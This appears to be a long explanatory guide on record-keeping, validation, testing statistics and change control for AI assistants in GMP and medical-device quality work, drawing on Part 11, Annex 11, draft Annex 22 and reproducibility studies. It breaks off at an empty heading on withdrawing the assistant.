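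A signed record must show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as review, approval or authorship. Unless the system uses biometrics, signing requires two components, such as a user name and a password. Only the first signing needs both in one continuous session. A reviewer who approves 50 deviation summaries in a session could therefore sign 49 of them with only a password, and all 50 signatures would look equally good to an inspector.

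Only the owner of an electronic signature may use it. An agent that logs in as the reviewer and presses "approve" would break this rule even with the reviewer's consent. Agents need their own accounts, without the power to sign, so that the audit trail separates their entries from people's.

Part 11 exempts records that firms keep only because of the food safety rules in part 117. IntuitionLabs' *21 CFR Part 11* (2025) explains that the FDA also uses discretion in enforcing some of Part 11's provisions on validation, audit trails, retention and copying. That discretion does not extend to the predicate rules.

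### Annex 11 and its draft revision

The EU equivalent is the European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011). The revision, PIC/S's *Annex 11*, went to consultation alongside draft Annex 22 in July 2025. It is much more specific about audit trails and much longer, at 19 pages instead of five according to *EMA Issues Revised Annex 11, New Annex 22, And Associated Documents* (Calcott, 2025).

| | Part 11 | Annex 11 in force | Draft Annex 11 |
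|---|---|---|---|
| What the audit trail covers | Actions that create, modify or delete records | GMP-relevant changes and deletions, depending on risk | All manual user interactions |
| Reason for a change | Not mentioned | The firm documents it | The system asks for it when data changes |
| Review of the audit trail | Not mentioned | Regular | By someone not directly involved, normally before batch release |
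| What a signature shows | Name, date, time and meaning | Date and time | Name, user name, date, time and meaning, with the role where applicable |
| Changes after signing | The signature must stay linked to its record | The link must be permanent | The system blocks the change or shows the record as unsigned |

The draft requires the system to log manual interactions. If an investigator accepts a paragraph drafted by an assistant, the system must log that click. The clause doesn't cover the search that chose the passages or the model's writing of the text, because neither is manual. The draft's glossary defines an audit trail more broadly, as a record that allows people to reconstruct how an electronic record came about, and a firm would need to log the assistant's steps to meet that definition. But a vendor could follow the narrower clause and sell a system that logs every click and none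 of the retrieved passages.

EMA aimed to finish Annex 11 and the rewritten documentation chapter of the GMP guide by the end of 2026, according to GMP Publishing's *EMA*. Publication may come later, because the target dates for other chapters in EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* are for delivering a final text to the Commission. *European GMP Regulations* (Paris, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the drafting group had sorted about 2,900 comments on Annex 11 but had not yet reviewed them in detail. The 2011 text applies until the Commission publishes a revision. A firm choosing an assistant now should still check it against the draft, because adding a proper audit trail later is expensive.

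### Data integrity

Inspectors also judge records against the ALCOA principles, which say a record should be attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate. The draft Annex 11 uses a longer version, ALCOA+, which adds complete, consistent, enduring and available. *The Evolution of ALCOA*, a post on a quality blog, traces a tenth principle, traceability, to EMA's 2023 guideline on computer systems in clinical trials. The draft documentation chapter includes all ten, according to the news article *EMA: Chapter 4*.

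Several of these principles are easy to break when using an assistant. If an investigator pastes the assistant's paragraph into a report under their own name, the paragraph becomes hard to attribute. If the system keeps only the edited version, the original is lost. Accuracy here means recording what happened, so if the assistant gave the speed limit as 72, the record should still show 72, with the correction to 60 beside it.

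The system needs to keep discarded answers, because someone who dislikes an answer can ask again and may get a different one. If an investigator asks for a grade five times and keeps the only "minor", a record containing just that answer is misleading. Audit-trail reviewers also need the other four answers to see the repetition, which the draft Annex 11 lists among the things they should look for.

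### When a chat becomes a quality record

Neither Part 11 nor Annex 11 has a rule for chats. Suzuki (2026) describes one approach in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, a study of assistants that check device documents against requirements. Suzuki treats the expert's recorded judgment as the quality record and the assistant's output as a separate assessment record, and assumes that the firm keeps the assessment record with the quality record whenever the expert relied on the output.

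A sensible test for whether to keep an exchange with the assistant is whether a decision relied on it. If an operator asks where to find a form, nobody needs the exchange afterwards. If an investigator asks for a summary of earlier deviations and uses it to rule out a cause, the exchange belongs with the investigation record. When the assistant drafts a report and every fact in it comes from the press log, the approved report and the log may be enough to explain the decision, though the draft would help to show where an error came from.

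The test fails when an operator asks whether ten minutes above the speed limit needs a report and the assistant answers "no". There is then no deviation record to attach the exchange to, and the chat may be the only evidence that anyone noticed the speed. The firm can't identify such exchanges in advance, so the assistant should store every exchange automatically and let staff link one to a quality record when they use the answer. At 50 questions a day, about 11,000 exchanges a year would need little storage. The firm can delete exchanges sooner if a reviewer has confirmed that nobody relied on them.

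Storing everything may discourage staff from asking honest questions if they think a manager will read them, and a new employee who is afraid of looking ignorant may guess instead. Firms can reduce this problem by limiting who may read unlinked exchanges and by not using them to assess performance. They should not promise secrecy, since an inspector may ask to see the system.

### Answers from an unapproved chatbot

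Quality staff who consult public chatbots without permission usually leave no trace of it at the firm, so it is hard to know how often this happens. An investigator might photograph the press log, upload the photo to a chatbot through a personal account, and type the suggested grade into the deviation form. The audit trail would correctly show that the investigator entered "minor" at 02:14, but it would contain no record of the chatbot, and the reviewer would take the grade for the investigator's own judgment.

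The chatbot could not have based its grade on the site's procedures unless the investigator uploaded them too. If people later learn that the chatbot handles speed deviations badly, the firm can't search for the decisions the chatbot influenced. The text of the chat may also be in an account that the firm can't access and the investigator can delete.

Existing rules already make the use of personal chatbot accounts hard to defend. Annex 11 calls for a formal agreement with any outside company that processes data for a GMP system, and an up-to-date list of the relevant systems. A personal account has no such agreement and is not on the list. Part 11 requires extra protection, such as encryption, for open systems, where the people responsible for the records do not control access. A public chatbot appears to be an open system if staff create or keep required records in it.

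The rules don't require a record of every influence on someone's thinking, and a firm that tried to create one would fail. Nobody logs a conversation with a colleague or a look in a textbook, but an inspector can interview the colleague and open the textbook. A chatbot's answer, however, may be impossible to recover, and asking the same question again may produce a different one.

When a firm discovers such use, it should ask the employee to export the conversation and file it with the export date, so that nobody mistakes it for a record saved at the time. Someone else should then make the judgment again from the original evidence. If the employee has deleted the conversation, a note of what they remember is better than nothing, if it is clearly labelled as a recollection.

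Blocking chatbots on company computers will not stop people from using them on their phones. Providing an approved assistant that is available on night shifts, and asking on the deviation form whether the writer used any other AI tool, would probably help more. Some people will answer falsely, and harshly punishing those who answer truthfully would make that more common. The FDA learned about the AI agents at Purolea because the firm mentioned them, and an inspector elsewhere may have no other way to find out.

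### The record, field by field

The table shows an invented record that would let a stranger follow one use of an assistant in the tablet-press investigation. The investigator asked about earlier speed deviations, and the assistant found six of the seven relevant ones. "Route" is Suzuki's term for how a firm reaches a model, such as through the developer's own service or another company's cloud platform.

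| Field | What to keep | Entry for the tablet-press deviation |
|---|---|---|
| User, time and linked record | Who asked, when, and for which quality record | Investigator A; 3 November 2026, 09:42; deviation 118 |
| Question | The exact words and any attachments | "What do earlier speed deviations on this press suggest about the cause?"; press log attached |
| Search | The collection, filters and date of the index | 400 closed deviations; filter "turret speed"; index of 2 November |
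| Retrieved passages | The full text, with each document's number, version and status | Extracts from six deviation reports, all closed; changeover procedure, version 5, in force |
| Prompt template | The standing instructions, with a version number | "Investigation summary", version 3 |
| Model and route | The exact version returned, and the service used | Model M, version of 3 September 2026, through cloud platform C |
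| Settings | What the firm requested and what the service accepted | Seed 0 accepted; temperature 0 rejected; reasoning at the default level |
| Output | The complete text before any editing | "All six earlier cases were operator error. The same cause is likely here." |
| Changes and reasons | The old text, the new text, who changed it and why | Investigator A replaced "operator error" with "wrong settings file". A separate search found a seventh case, and the press log shows another product's settings |
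| Decision | The conclusion and the evidence for it | Grade raised from minor to major; investigation extended to other batches |
| Signatures | Name, date, time and meaning | Investigator A, author, 4 November, 15:10; Reviewer B, approval, 5 November, 11:25 |

If the retrieved passages are kept on file, someone can find out why the assistant missed the seventh deviation. The report of that deviation is not among the passages, so the search failed to retrieve it. If the report had been there, the fault would have been that the model received it and left it out of the answer. The two faults need different repairs, and nobody could tell from the output alone which one had occurred.

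The system should store the procedure text that the model received, or an identifier that always leads to that version, because an ordinary link may open a newer version a year later. It should record the prompt template in the same way. An instruction to keep answers to two sentences could explain why a summary left out an exception, and the investigator who asked the question may never have seen that instruction.

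Reviewers should write out their reasons, though one sentence that names the evidence is enough. If the form offers a menu with "AI error" as an option, tired reviewers will tend to choose it, and the firm won't learn which errors its assistant makes. When reviewers grade a deviation before seeing the assistant's proposal, the record should include both grades and their times so that others can confirm the order later.

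For an agent, the record must also include each database query and the rows it returned. An explanation the model gives later is no substitute for them.

### Whether the same request gives the same answer

With all these fields stored, an auditor could send the same request again and compare the results. In October 2026, Suzuki tested how well this works on seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each through two routes, for a total of 14 commercial deployments.

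Suzuki wrote 70 prompts from public FDA documents on blood glucose meters. Each prompt contained one requirement from FDA guidance and between 12,000 and 500,000 characters of documents. The model had to answer "Satisfied", "Not satisfied" or "Cannot determine", give a reason and quote its evidence. Every deployment received each prompt five times a day on two consecutive days, in byte-identical requests.

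One requirement was that a study use at least two meters and take at least ten measurements per glucose level on each. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 answered "Satisfied" and quoted a study with ten meters. In the next, it answered "Not satisfied" and quoted another study in the same document, with five meters and two measurements each. In the other three runs that day, it answered "Cannot determine", so an investigator who preferred any one of these answers could have picked a run that gave it.

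No deployment gave identical output for every prompt, and 12 of the 14 changed at least one label over the two days. The table gives some of the first day's results.

| Model and route | Prompts where the label changed (of 70) | Cited passages changed | Any part of the output changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini API | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Amazon Bedrock | 0 | 1 | 2 |
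| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude API | 4 | 11 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI API | 6 | 11 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude API | 11 | 23 | 70 |
| GPT-6 Luna, Azure OpenAI | 18 | 25 | 70 |
| Gemma 4 31B, on Suzuki's own server | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In 12 of the 14 deployments, the cited passages changed on more prompts than the labels did. Reviewers check those passages, so if two reviewers receive the same label with different evidence, one might reject an answer that the other had good grounds to accept.

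Setting the temperature to zero, as is usually advised, helped little. Eight deployments rejected the setting, and Google's four accepted it but, according to Google's documentation, ignored it. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 ran at zero without extra reasoning, and it still changed four labels through one of its routes. Turning reasoning down increased the number of prompts with a changed label in seven of the eight deployments that allowed it, including from 14 to 42 for GPT-6 Luna through OpenAI's own service.

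Most quality assistants send the model a few retrieved passages rather than whole documents, so Suzuki also tried 49 short prompts of that kind. Nine deployments still changed some part of their output on nearly every prompt, although the label changed on at most seven prompts. Three deployments reproduced their output exactly on all 49 prompts within a day.

Testing on a single day can miss changes in a model's answers. On each of two days, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same label in all five runs of each prompt. But between the two days, the label changed for one prompt through one route and for two prompts through the other, although the model's name stayed the same.

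Five matching runs on one prompt are also weak evidence that a label is stable. If each run has probability p of giving a different label from the usual one, the chance of five runs without a change is (1 − p)^5. This equals 0.05 when p is about 0.45, so five matching runs rule out, at 95 percent confidence, only chances of change above about 45 percent.

These effect sizes are not a reliable guide for a medicines plant, because Suzuki used public summaries, which often lack the detail needed to assess a requirement, and many of the changes were to or from "Cannot determine". Answers to a clear question about one procedure would probably vary less. Still, two runs of the same prompt on Claude Opus 5.5 gave different labels about 8 percent of the time. At that rate, a firm that reran 1,000 similar assessments would expect about 80 labels to change, even with the same model and prompts.

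### A system that repeated every stage

Suzuki also built a system designed to give identical results at every stage, from reading the PDF to writing the assessment. The company's own server runs an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. The system gives each stage's output a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character changes. By comparing hashes, Suzuki could find the first stage at which two runs differed.

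When a server handles several requests at once, the way it handles them can alter the output. Suzuki's biggest change was to use a mode that makes each result independent of the other requests. In a test with eight senders at once, the model repeated every output with this mode on. With it off, the output varied on 58 of the 70 prompts and the label on five. The mode made the run 18 percent slower.

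Many retrieval systems save time by looking for approximately the closest passages. One common product returned different results for three of 33 queries after Suzuki rebuilt its index from the same data in the same order. The new system instead compares the question with every passage for the device.

The main test used 337 FDA documents and 776 assessments. Suzuki ran it again from an empty database, interrupted it, reversed the order of the documents, changed the number of simultaneous requests, moved it to another machine with the same model of graphics processor, and repeated it on a later day. Every hash matched. A second set of 85 documents on infusion pumps also gave identical results in four runs.

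Suzuki moved the same software from an Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 processor to an H100. The extracted text changed in ten of the 43 documents that needed optical character recognition, and every document's numerical representation changed slightly. The retrieved passages differed for 126 of the 776 assessments, and the label differed for 34. In 30 of those 34, the model had received exactly the same prompt on both processors. Eleven days later, a second H100 machine reproduced the first one's results exactly, so the change of processor caused the differences, not chance.

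A server setting had a similar effect. When Suzuki reduced the amount of input text the server could process in one step and ran eight assessments at a time, six labels changed in one run and eight in another. A firm that wants repeatable output therefore has to record the processor and the server settings along with the model.

Suzuki works for GFLOPS, the company that sells this system, and has a provisional patent application on it. The software is proprietary, and nobody outside the company has yet reproduced the result. The findings on commercial deployments are easier to check, since any customer can send the same request five times. The whole study measures reproducibility, which does not establish correctness because a system can give the same wrong answer every time. Suzuki did not count how many of the assessments were right.

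### Whether a stored output is enough

Some would argue that a firm needs only to store what the assistant wrote, without being able to generate it again. An inspector wants to know what the reviewer saw and did, and a complete record shows that. Nobody expects human judgment to be repeatable either. A Qualified Person might reach a different conclusion about the same batch a year later, and the original certification would still stand. A firm can also store answers from any model and still have them after the vendor withdraws it.

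Suzuki argues that firms should also be able to regenerate the output, but acknowledges that no regulation requires this. Draft Annex 22 would require deterministic models, but only in critical applications. One of Suzuki's reasons is that a matching result shows that the system still produces the stored output. This helps less against tampering than it seems to, because a hash saved when the output was produced can reveal a later change to the stored text without rerunning the model.

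Regenerating an answer tests whether the record is complete, which storing the answer can't do. If an auditor enters the recorded question, passages, template and settings and gets exactly the same output, the record very probably contains everything that shaped the answer. If a repeatable system gives a different output, something is missing from the record or has changed. In most commercial deployments, a difference doesn't show this, because the output might have varied anyway. A repeatable system also lets a firm that is testing a software update list exactly which assessments the update would affect.

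The stored record matters far more than repeatability for reconstructing a single decision. In the tablet-press case, the inspector needs to see that the assistant attributed the problem to the operator, that the investigator found a seventh deviation, and that the press log supported the change. Running the model again would add almost nothing, and the press log is better evidence of the cause than any number of matching outputs. Repeatability is worth having where an assistant makes thousands of similar assessments and the firm must decide which ones to recheck after a change. Even there, a firm should not choose a less accurate model only because its errors are repeatable.

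A firm that uses a model for an important label can, if the model's answers vary between runs, run it several times and store every result. It should decide beforehand how to handle disagreement between the results, for instance by having a person grade the case without seeing any of the model's labels. Otherwise the extra runs only give people more answers to choose from.

### Records that outlast the model

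EU device manufacturers must keep technical documentation for at least ten years after the last device goes on the market, or 15 years for implantable devices. If a firm assesses an infusion pump with an assistant in 2026 and sells the last pump in 2032, it must keep the documentation until 2042. The EU guide sets a shorter period for medicine batch records: one year after the batch expires or five years after certification, whichever is longer. Meanwhile, Suzuki points out that providers of hosted models retire them on a few months' notice.

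A request for a retired model may be answered by a different model without any error message. On 8 October 2026, while Suzuki's measurements were under way, Google announced that it was phasing out Gemini 3.5 Flash and would automatically send requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A firm that records only the model it requested could file the new model's answers under the old model's name. The record should therefore include the version that the service reports, although some services report only a general name.

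Hosting an open-weight model helps because the firm can archive the model's files and the software that runs it. Suzuki recommends keeping both with the records. But the files may be of limited use once nobody sells the same processor, since the H100 test showed that a different processor can change the labels. Suzuki recommends then rerunning the assessments on the new hardware and listing the ones that changed, after which the firm has the old results only as stored text.

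Firms should therefore plan for a time when they can read the record but not run the assistant. The questions, passages and outputs should be kept in ordinary files that people can open and search without the vendor's software. Under the draft Annex 11, contracts should include an exit strategy that leaves the manufacturer in control of its data, people should be able to search and sort archives, and firms should verify migrated records before deleting the originals. A vendor that deletes chat logs after 30 days is a more immediate threat than a retired model, so the firm should export the logs regularly from the first day.

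A firm can test its records by trying to reconstruct a decision from them. Once a year, someone who had no part in a closed deviation could use its archived file, without the assistant, to explain what the reviewer saw, what they changed and why. If that person has to ask the investigator for help, the firm learns which field is missing while the investigator still works there.

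## Testing the assistant and controlling changes

A complete record helps a firm find out why an answer was wrong, but by then the affected tablets may have reached patients. So the firm has to test the assistant before staff rely on it. Annex 11 already requires firms to validate computerised systems in medicines plants, and ISO 13485 requires device makers to validate the software in their quality systems, including after a change.

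Draft Annex 22 contains the most detailed steps for AI. They would be optional for the non-critical work in which the draft allows language models, but they could become more important. Suzuki, citing the report of EMA's June workshop, which was published on 2 October 2026, says the drafting group has discussed allowing generative models under a risk-based strategy.

The industry body ISPE (2025) published the 290-page *ISPE GAMP Guide: Artificial Intelligence* in July 2025, the month the consultation on the draft opened. *New GAMP® Guide Addresses Challenges Posed by AI-Enabled Computerized Systems*, by the guide's leaders (Stockton, Staib and Heitmann, 2025), explains that the guide covers testing, monitoring with live data, changes, incidents and the supplier's part in each. The guide has no legal force, but it is a practical place to start because it treats AI as an extension of the software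 validation that quality departments already know.

### What the assistant is for

A firm can't test an assistant for "deviation management", because the phrase covers too many tasks. Drapeau suggests a description as narrow as "retrieve and summarize potentially related closed deviations for human investigation". An assistant that does this well may still be poor at determining a root cause from the same records, so a firm that wants to use it for both tasks has to test each one separately.

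Under clause 3.1 of the PIC/S draft, the description should also cover the inputs, including rare ones, and the model's known limitations. A process expert is responsible for making sure the description is adequate. In a tablet plant, the description might limit the assistant to questions in English from quality staff about one site's current procedures. It might exclude operators' questions during a run, questions about deviation grades, and questions about the sterile products made in the next building. The software should enforce these limits where it can, since a notice on the screen won't stop someone from asking an excluded question.

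The firm also has to consider what an agent could do if a control failed. *VITAL*, a framework for validating agents in drug development (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026), recommends basing the risk rating on everything the agent could reach through its tools and credentials. An agent that is supposed only to read the deviation database, but logs in with an account that can edit it, should count as able to edit it. Switching the agent to a read-only account would be a simple fix.

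The team, mostly from AstraZeneca, IQVIA and NVIDIA, built the framework from 113 documents and 18 interviews and applied it to four clinical-trial tasks. They have not yet shown whether different assessors would reach the same result with it. A factory would also need to adapt it.

### How well people do the task now

Clause 4.3 of the draft, "No decrease", requires acceptance criteria at least as high as the performance of the process the model replaces. A firm can meet this requirement only if it knows how often its staff are wrong, and Drapeau points out that most organisations have never measured this.

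Suppose a firm wants the assistant to sort deviations by type of cause. It could take 200 closed deviations and have two experts sort each one again from the original evidence, without seeing the original label. A third expert would settle disagreements. If 16 of the original labels are wrong, their error rate is 8 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 5 to 13 percent. If the assistant gets 14 of the same 200 wrong, the difference of two could easily be chance. Clause 4.3 doesn't specify how certain the firm must be, so the firm should decide before the test how large a possible loss of accuracy it would accept.

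A baseline for answering questions is harder to get, because nobody records the wrong answers that colleagues give each other. To estimate one, the firm can give staff some of the test questions and let them answer with the documents they use now. ISPE objected in its comments on the draft that AI may change a process so much that a direct comparison is impossible. This can happen when operators who used to ask a supervisor twice a week start asking the assistant ten times a day. The firm can still compare later results, such as how many departures from procedure auditors find on the line.

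A comparison of the assistant with staff should cover the whole process, including review. Suppose 6 percent of staff-written summaries contain errors and reviewers catch 60 percent of the faulty ones, so 2.4 percent of all summaries get through with errors. Only 4 percent of the assistant's summaries contain errors, but reviewers trust it more and catch just 30 percent of the faulty ones, so 2.8 percent get through. The plant would end up with more faulty summaries even though the assistant makes fewer errors than the staff it replaces.

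Drapeau compares this to how drug makers test sterile filling. They run the line with a nutrient medium instead of the product, and the room, the equipment and the operators pass or fail together. Burugupalli and colleagues likewise treat human review as a control that the firm must validate as part of the workflow. For a quality assistant, this means having the actual reviewers check its drafts at their normal pace, with errors planted in some of the drafts.

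### Building the test set

The test questions should come from real work, such as emails to the quality department, old deviation forms and the logs of a small pilot. For each question, an expert lists the points a correct answer must contain and the document version that supports them. The draft calls for a process that makes these reference answers correct to a very high degree, and suggests having several experts verify them independently. It also advises against generating test data with AI, so a firm would have to fully justify using a question set like the one GPT-4 wrote for the Roche assistant.

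A test set drawn only from common questions will be too easy, so it should also include questions that no site procedure answers, questions about a procedure that has recently changed, and questions where the user needs to know something they didn't ask about. Questions about pairs of products with nearly identical instructions are also useful, because the assistant can find a current, approved document for the wrong product.

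*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends measuring results that matter in the regulated work, such as error rates in documentation, instead of relying only on general language scores. A fluency or relevance score would not show whether the assistant told the operator to keep the affected tablets apart.

Retrieval can spoil a test even if the model never saw the answers in training. If the test asks for the cause of a closed deviation and the final report is in the document store, the assistant can look up the answer. The firm should remove those reports from the test index or use deviations that closed after the index date.

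Bhetwal and colleagues argue that a firm can use a set of questions with reference answers to assemble much of the technical evidence for change control before the system accesses production records. That evidence must cover the answers themselves, because a query can pass an automatic check and still return the wrong rows.

### Setting the acceptance criteria

Clause 4.2 makes a process expert responsible for defining the criteria, and the firm must approve them before acceptance testing starts. If the firm approved them afterwards, a team that had spent a year on the project would be tempted to accept whatever score it got. ISPE asked regulators to delete the sentence that contains both requirements, arguing that the annex should describe what to achieve, not how. The sentence is worth keeping because a vendor or an IT department can measure an error rate but may not know which errors would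 harm a patient.

One overall score is too crude, because whether an error rate is acceptable depends on what the errors are. At the 89 percent accuracy from the AI Act test, about 33 of 300 answers would be wrong or incomplete. The limits in this table are invented examples for an assistant that answers questions from quality staff.

| Kind of error | Example | Limit in 300 questions |
|---|---|---|
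| Could affect a product or patient | Leaves out the instruction to keep the affected tablets apart | None |
| Wrong, but the user would probably notice | Gives the wrong section of the right procedure | 6 |
| Wastes time | Cites two procedures that have no bearing on the question | 30 |

### How many questions are enough

If the true rate of dangerous errors is p, the chance that n randomly chosen questions reveal none is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the upper limit of a one-sided 95 percent confidence interval after a test with no errors:

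p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this is close to 3/n.

| Questions, with no errors found | Upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 70 | 4.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the assistant gives no dangerous answers in a test of 300 questions, its true rate of dangerous answers could still be as high as 1 percent, or 110 a year at a plant where staff ask 11,000 questions annually. Lowering that limit to 0.1 percent takes about ten times as many test questions. If an expert needs 15 minutes to write and mark each one, the work grows from 75 hours to 750.

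A test that allows no dangerous errors can also fail good assistants. An assistant with a true dangerous-error rate of 0.5 percent has only a 22 percent chance of answering 300 questions without one. If it makes one, the upper limit on its error rate rises to about 1.6 percent. A firm that expects this can plan a larger test from the start, since 473 questions with one error give the same 1 percent upper limit as 300 with none. It should not keep adding questions after a failure until the assistant passes.

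The formula assumes that the test questions are a random sample of the questions staff will ask. The firm learns little more from 300 rewordings of 30 questions than from the original 30. Running each question several times is still useful because the output can vary, but repeated runs don't count as extra questions.

### Dividing the questions by site, product and risk

A low overall error rate can hide a site where the assistant is often wrong. Suppose one site produces 5 percent of a company's deviations, and the assistant gets 40 percent of them wrong, compared with 1 percent elsewhere. The overall error rate is 0.05 × 40 + 0.95 × 1, or about 3 percent. A random sample of 300 deviations would include about 15 from that site, about six of them with wrong answers, and reviewers would notice the pattern only if they looked at the site separately.

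The draft therefore calls for dividing the inputs into subgroups where applicable, such as sites, equipment, materials and types of defect, and testing enough cases in each. This can take many more questions. If a firm splits 300 questions evenly among ten groups and finds no errors, the upper limit on each group's error rate is 9.5 percent. A limit of 1 percent for every group would again take about 3,000 questions in total.

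Few firms will pay for that, so it makes sense to test high-risk groups heavily, test the others lightly, and leave some out of the intended use until there is evidence for them. A firm that oversamples rare, dangerous questions must weight each group by its real share of the work before quoting an overall error rate.

### Running the test and approving the result

Before the test, the firm writes and approves a plan with the criteria, the test script and the scoring method. The test should use the interface, standing instructions and document store that staff will use. Experts mark the answers without knowing which version of the assistant produced them. The firm must document and investigate any unmet criterion or omitted question, which makes it harder to drop awkward questions quietly.

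The next step is a trial alongside normal work. Staff answer questions and write reports as before, the assistant does the same tasks, and someone compares the results before anyone relies on the assistant. Real users will ask vaguer questions than the experts wrote, with typing errors and missing product names.

In Pharmaceutical Online's *Implementing AI Solutions In GMP While Managing Risk*, Arif Azad, Pfizer's director of engineering validation, argues that a successful pilot proves the tool is feasible, but routine use also needs defined data sources, monitoring, exception handling and a plan for retiring the tool. The quality unit should see all four before it approves the assistant.

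Drapeau would tie the approval to a particular person, system, version and use. A reviewer who has shown that they can catch invented references in one assistant's deviation summaries would need a new assessment for another assistant or another task. Reassessing reviewers after every small update would take a lot of their time, but it is reasonable for a new model or a new kind of document, where they may meet errors they have never seen.

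### Draft requirements that fit language models badly

These clauses in the draft were written for narrower models, and some are hard to apply to a language model even if a firm wants to. For example, a firm can't prove that a vendor's model never trained on the firm's test data, but, as explained earlier, testing with new questions about the site's own procedures mostly solves that problem.

Keeping those questions secret is more difficult. For test data split from a larger pool, the draft allows no copies outside a protected store, but a firm can't test a hosted model without sending it the questions. The contract should forbid the vendor from keeping the questions or training on them. The firm can also contaminate the test. If a team edits the standing instructions after every failure and reruns the same 300 questions, the instructions will end up tailored to those questions. Clause 6.3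 helps expose this by requiring a record of how many times the firm has used the test data. The firm can prevent it by keeping a separate set of questions unused until the final test.

The draft also calls for test data to cover the "full sample space", meaning every kind of input within the intended use. That is manageable for a camera that inspects tablets but harder for a chat assistant, because staff can type anything into it. ISPE warned that inspectors might read the phrase as a demand for exhaustive testing, and proposed testing a range of common, rare and extreme cases instead.

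Sensitivity and specificity work for labels such as "accept" and "reject", but not for a three-page report that is right in 40 statements and wrong in two. ISPE proposed measures such as relevance and coherence for generated text, but a wrong answer can score well on both. Counting how many of the required points each answer includes is slower but comes closer to what plant staff need to know.

Configuration control means keeping the tested version fixed and detecting unauthorised changes, and it depends on who runs the model. Drapeau notes that when a vendor hosts the model, the vendor can change the weights, hidden instructions or safety filters on its own schedule.

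### The site that never had a high-risk deviation

The packaging-site case described earlier also shows what a test can miss. A tool trained on data from a sterile plant graded every deviation at a packaging site as medium or low, and the quality team approved each grade.

During a periodic review, Bhandari and the client compared a few months of grades by site. The tool had graded every deviation from one site medium or low, though some should have been high. It had been trained on data from a plant that made sterile products, not on data from this site, which did packaging. When a deviation didn't contain words from the training data, such as "sterile", the tool graded it low, or medium at most.

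The approvers, who saw one deviation at a time, had little chance of noticing this. If 10 percent of deviations at similar sites are high-risk, the chance of seeing none in ten deviations is 0.9^10, or 35 percent, so a short run of low grades could easily be a coincidence. In 40 deviations the chance is about 1.5 percent, which is low enough to investigate. A packaging site might have fewer serious events, though, so the pattern alone doesn't prove the grades are wrong. Someone still has to regrade a sample of the deviations from the original evidence.

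The company then tightened its change control and now requires a formal change and an assessment before the tool is used at a site it hasn't been trained on. A test set divided by site would probably have exposed the fault earlier, if it had included packaging.

Bhandari reports only that "some" grades were wrong at this unnamed client, so the account can't show how often such failures happen. A firm that buys a general language model can still create the same fault without training anything. If every example of a high-risk deviation in the model's standing instructions comes from a sterile plant, the model may well treat problems at other plants as less serious.

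### What to monitor

That case suggests watching the pattern of grades as well as the overrides. No single measure would catch every fault, because each depends on someone noticing something.

| What to monitor | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides, by task and reviewer | A new fault that reviewers recognise | Errors that look plausible |
| Grades or causes, by site and product | A group that the assistant treats differently | A fault that affects every group equally |
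| Complaints from patients and customers | Harm that got past every check | Recent errors, since complaints arrive late |
| Errors that audits and later investigations find | Wrong approvals | Cases that nobody reopened |
| The subjects and users of questions | Use outside the approved purpose | A familiar question with a new, wrong answer |

Overrides will vary by chance from month to month. The engineer Walter Shewhart developed the control chart to separate such variation from a change with a particular cause. For a share p in a sample of n, the usual limits are:

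p ± 3√(p(1 − p)/n)

Suppose reviewers normally override 6 percent of outputs and handle 200 in a month. The control limits are about 1 and 11 percent, so anything from 2 to 22 overrides is ordinary. A rise from 12 to 17 is probably chance, and a manager who asks staff to explain it is probably asking for a cause that doesn't exist. A fall to zero is outside the limits, and the firm can plant errors to help find out why. Dangerous errors are too rare for this kind of chart, so the firm should investigate each one.

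Some faults produce no overrides. *You Can't CAPA What You Can't Locate*, Kayla Britt's article in Pharmaceutical Online, describes a scenario in which an agent reads batch records and sends only the unusual ones to quality staff. The agent checks a result against a document that is current and approved but covers the wrong strength of the product. The result is within the limit for that strength, so the agent doesn't flag the record and the quality department approves it. To find this error, someone would have to check a random sample of the records the agent passed.

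Britt advises firms to establish, during validation, how often each type of failure occurs for each kind of input. A firm can then distinguish a probabilistic system's normal variation from a defect in one of its parts. The wrong product strength is a defect that the firm can locate and might fix with a filter on strength. Many investigations would end with retraining the reviewers, which would not fix the defect.

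### Controlling changes

Under clause 10.1, the firm should assess any change to the model, the system around it or the process it supports, and decide whether to test again. It needs to fully justify any decision not to retest. The amount of testing can depend on the change, much as it depends on risk in the FDA's software assurance guidance.

| Change | Suggested testing before use |
|---|---|
| New model version or hosting service | The full test set, comparing old and new answers one by one |
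| New standing instructions | The full set, with particular attention to omissions |
| New version of a procedure | A few questions about that procedure, and a check that the old version no longer appears |
| New site, product or language | New questions from that group, and a new human baseline |
| New users, such as operators on the line | A new assessment of the intended use, followed by a trial |
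| Fewer reviewers or more documents per reviewer | Planted errors at the new workload |

The average score is a poor way to judge a new model. Suppose the old version answers 290 of 300 questions correctly and the new one 294. The new version may have fixed nine errors and introduced five. If one of the five new errors is that a restart needs no approval, the firm should deal with the problem before installing the new version. Some of the 14 differences may be ordinary variation between runs, so the firm should repeat those questions several times on both versions.

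The model's name is not enough to identify what the firm tested because, as Suzuki found, the same model can behave differently through different hosting services. To detect changes that a vendor makes without notice, a firm can rerun a fixed set of questions every week. With 50 questions, it has a 92 percent chance of seeing at least one new error if the change introduces errors into 5 percent of answers, but only about a 39 percent chance if the change affects 1 percent. The weekly check is useful for detecting large faults, but the contract should still require advance notice of changes. EMA has asked experts how manufacturers can keep track of such changes when a cloud supplier runs the system.

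Documents change far more often than models. *Controls For Retrieval-Augmented Generation In GxP* (Köllisch and O'Connell, 2026) presents retrieval as a way to have a model draw on limited, validated data sets, which makes the document store part of what the firm has validated. A plant that revises 300 procedures a year can't run the full test after each revision. It can approve a routine update method once, with automatic checks that the new version is searchable and the old one has been removed, and reserve the full test for larger changes such as a new document template.

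### Withdrawing the assistant

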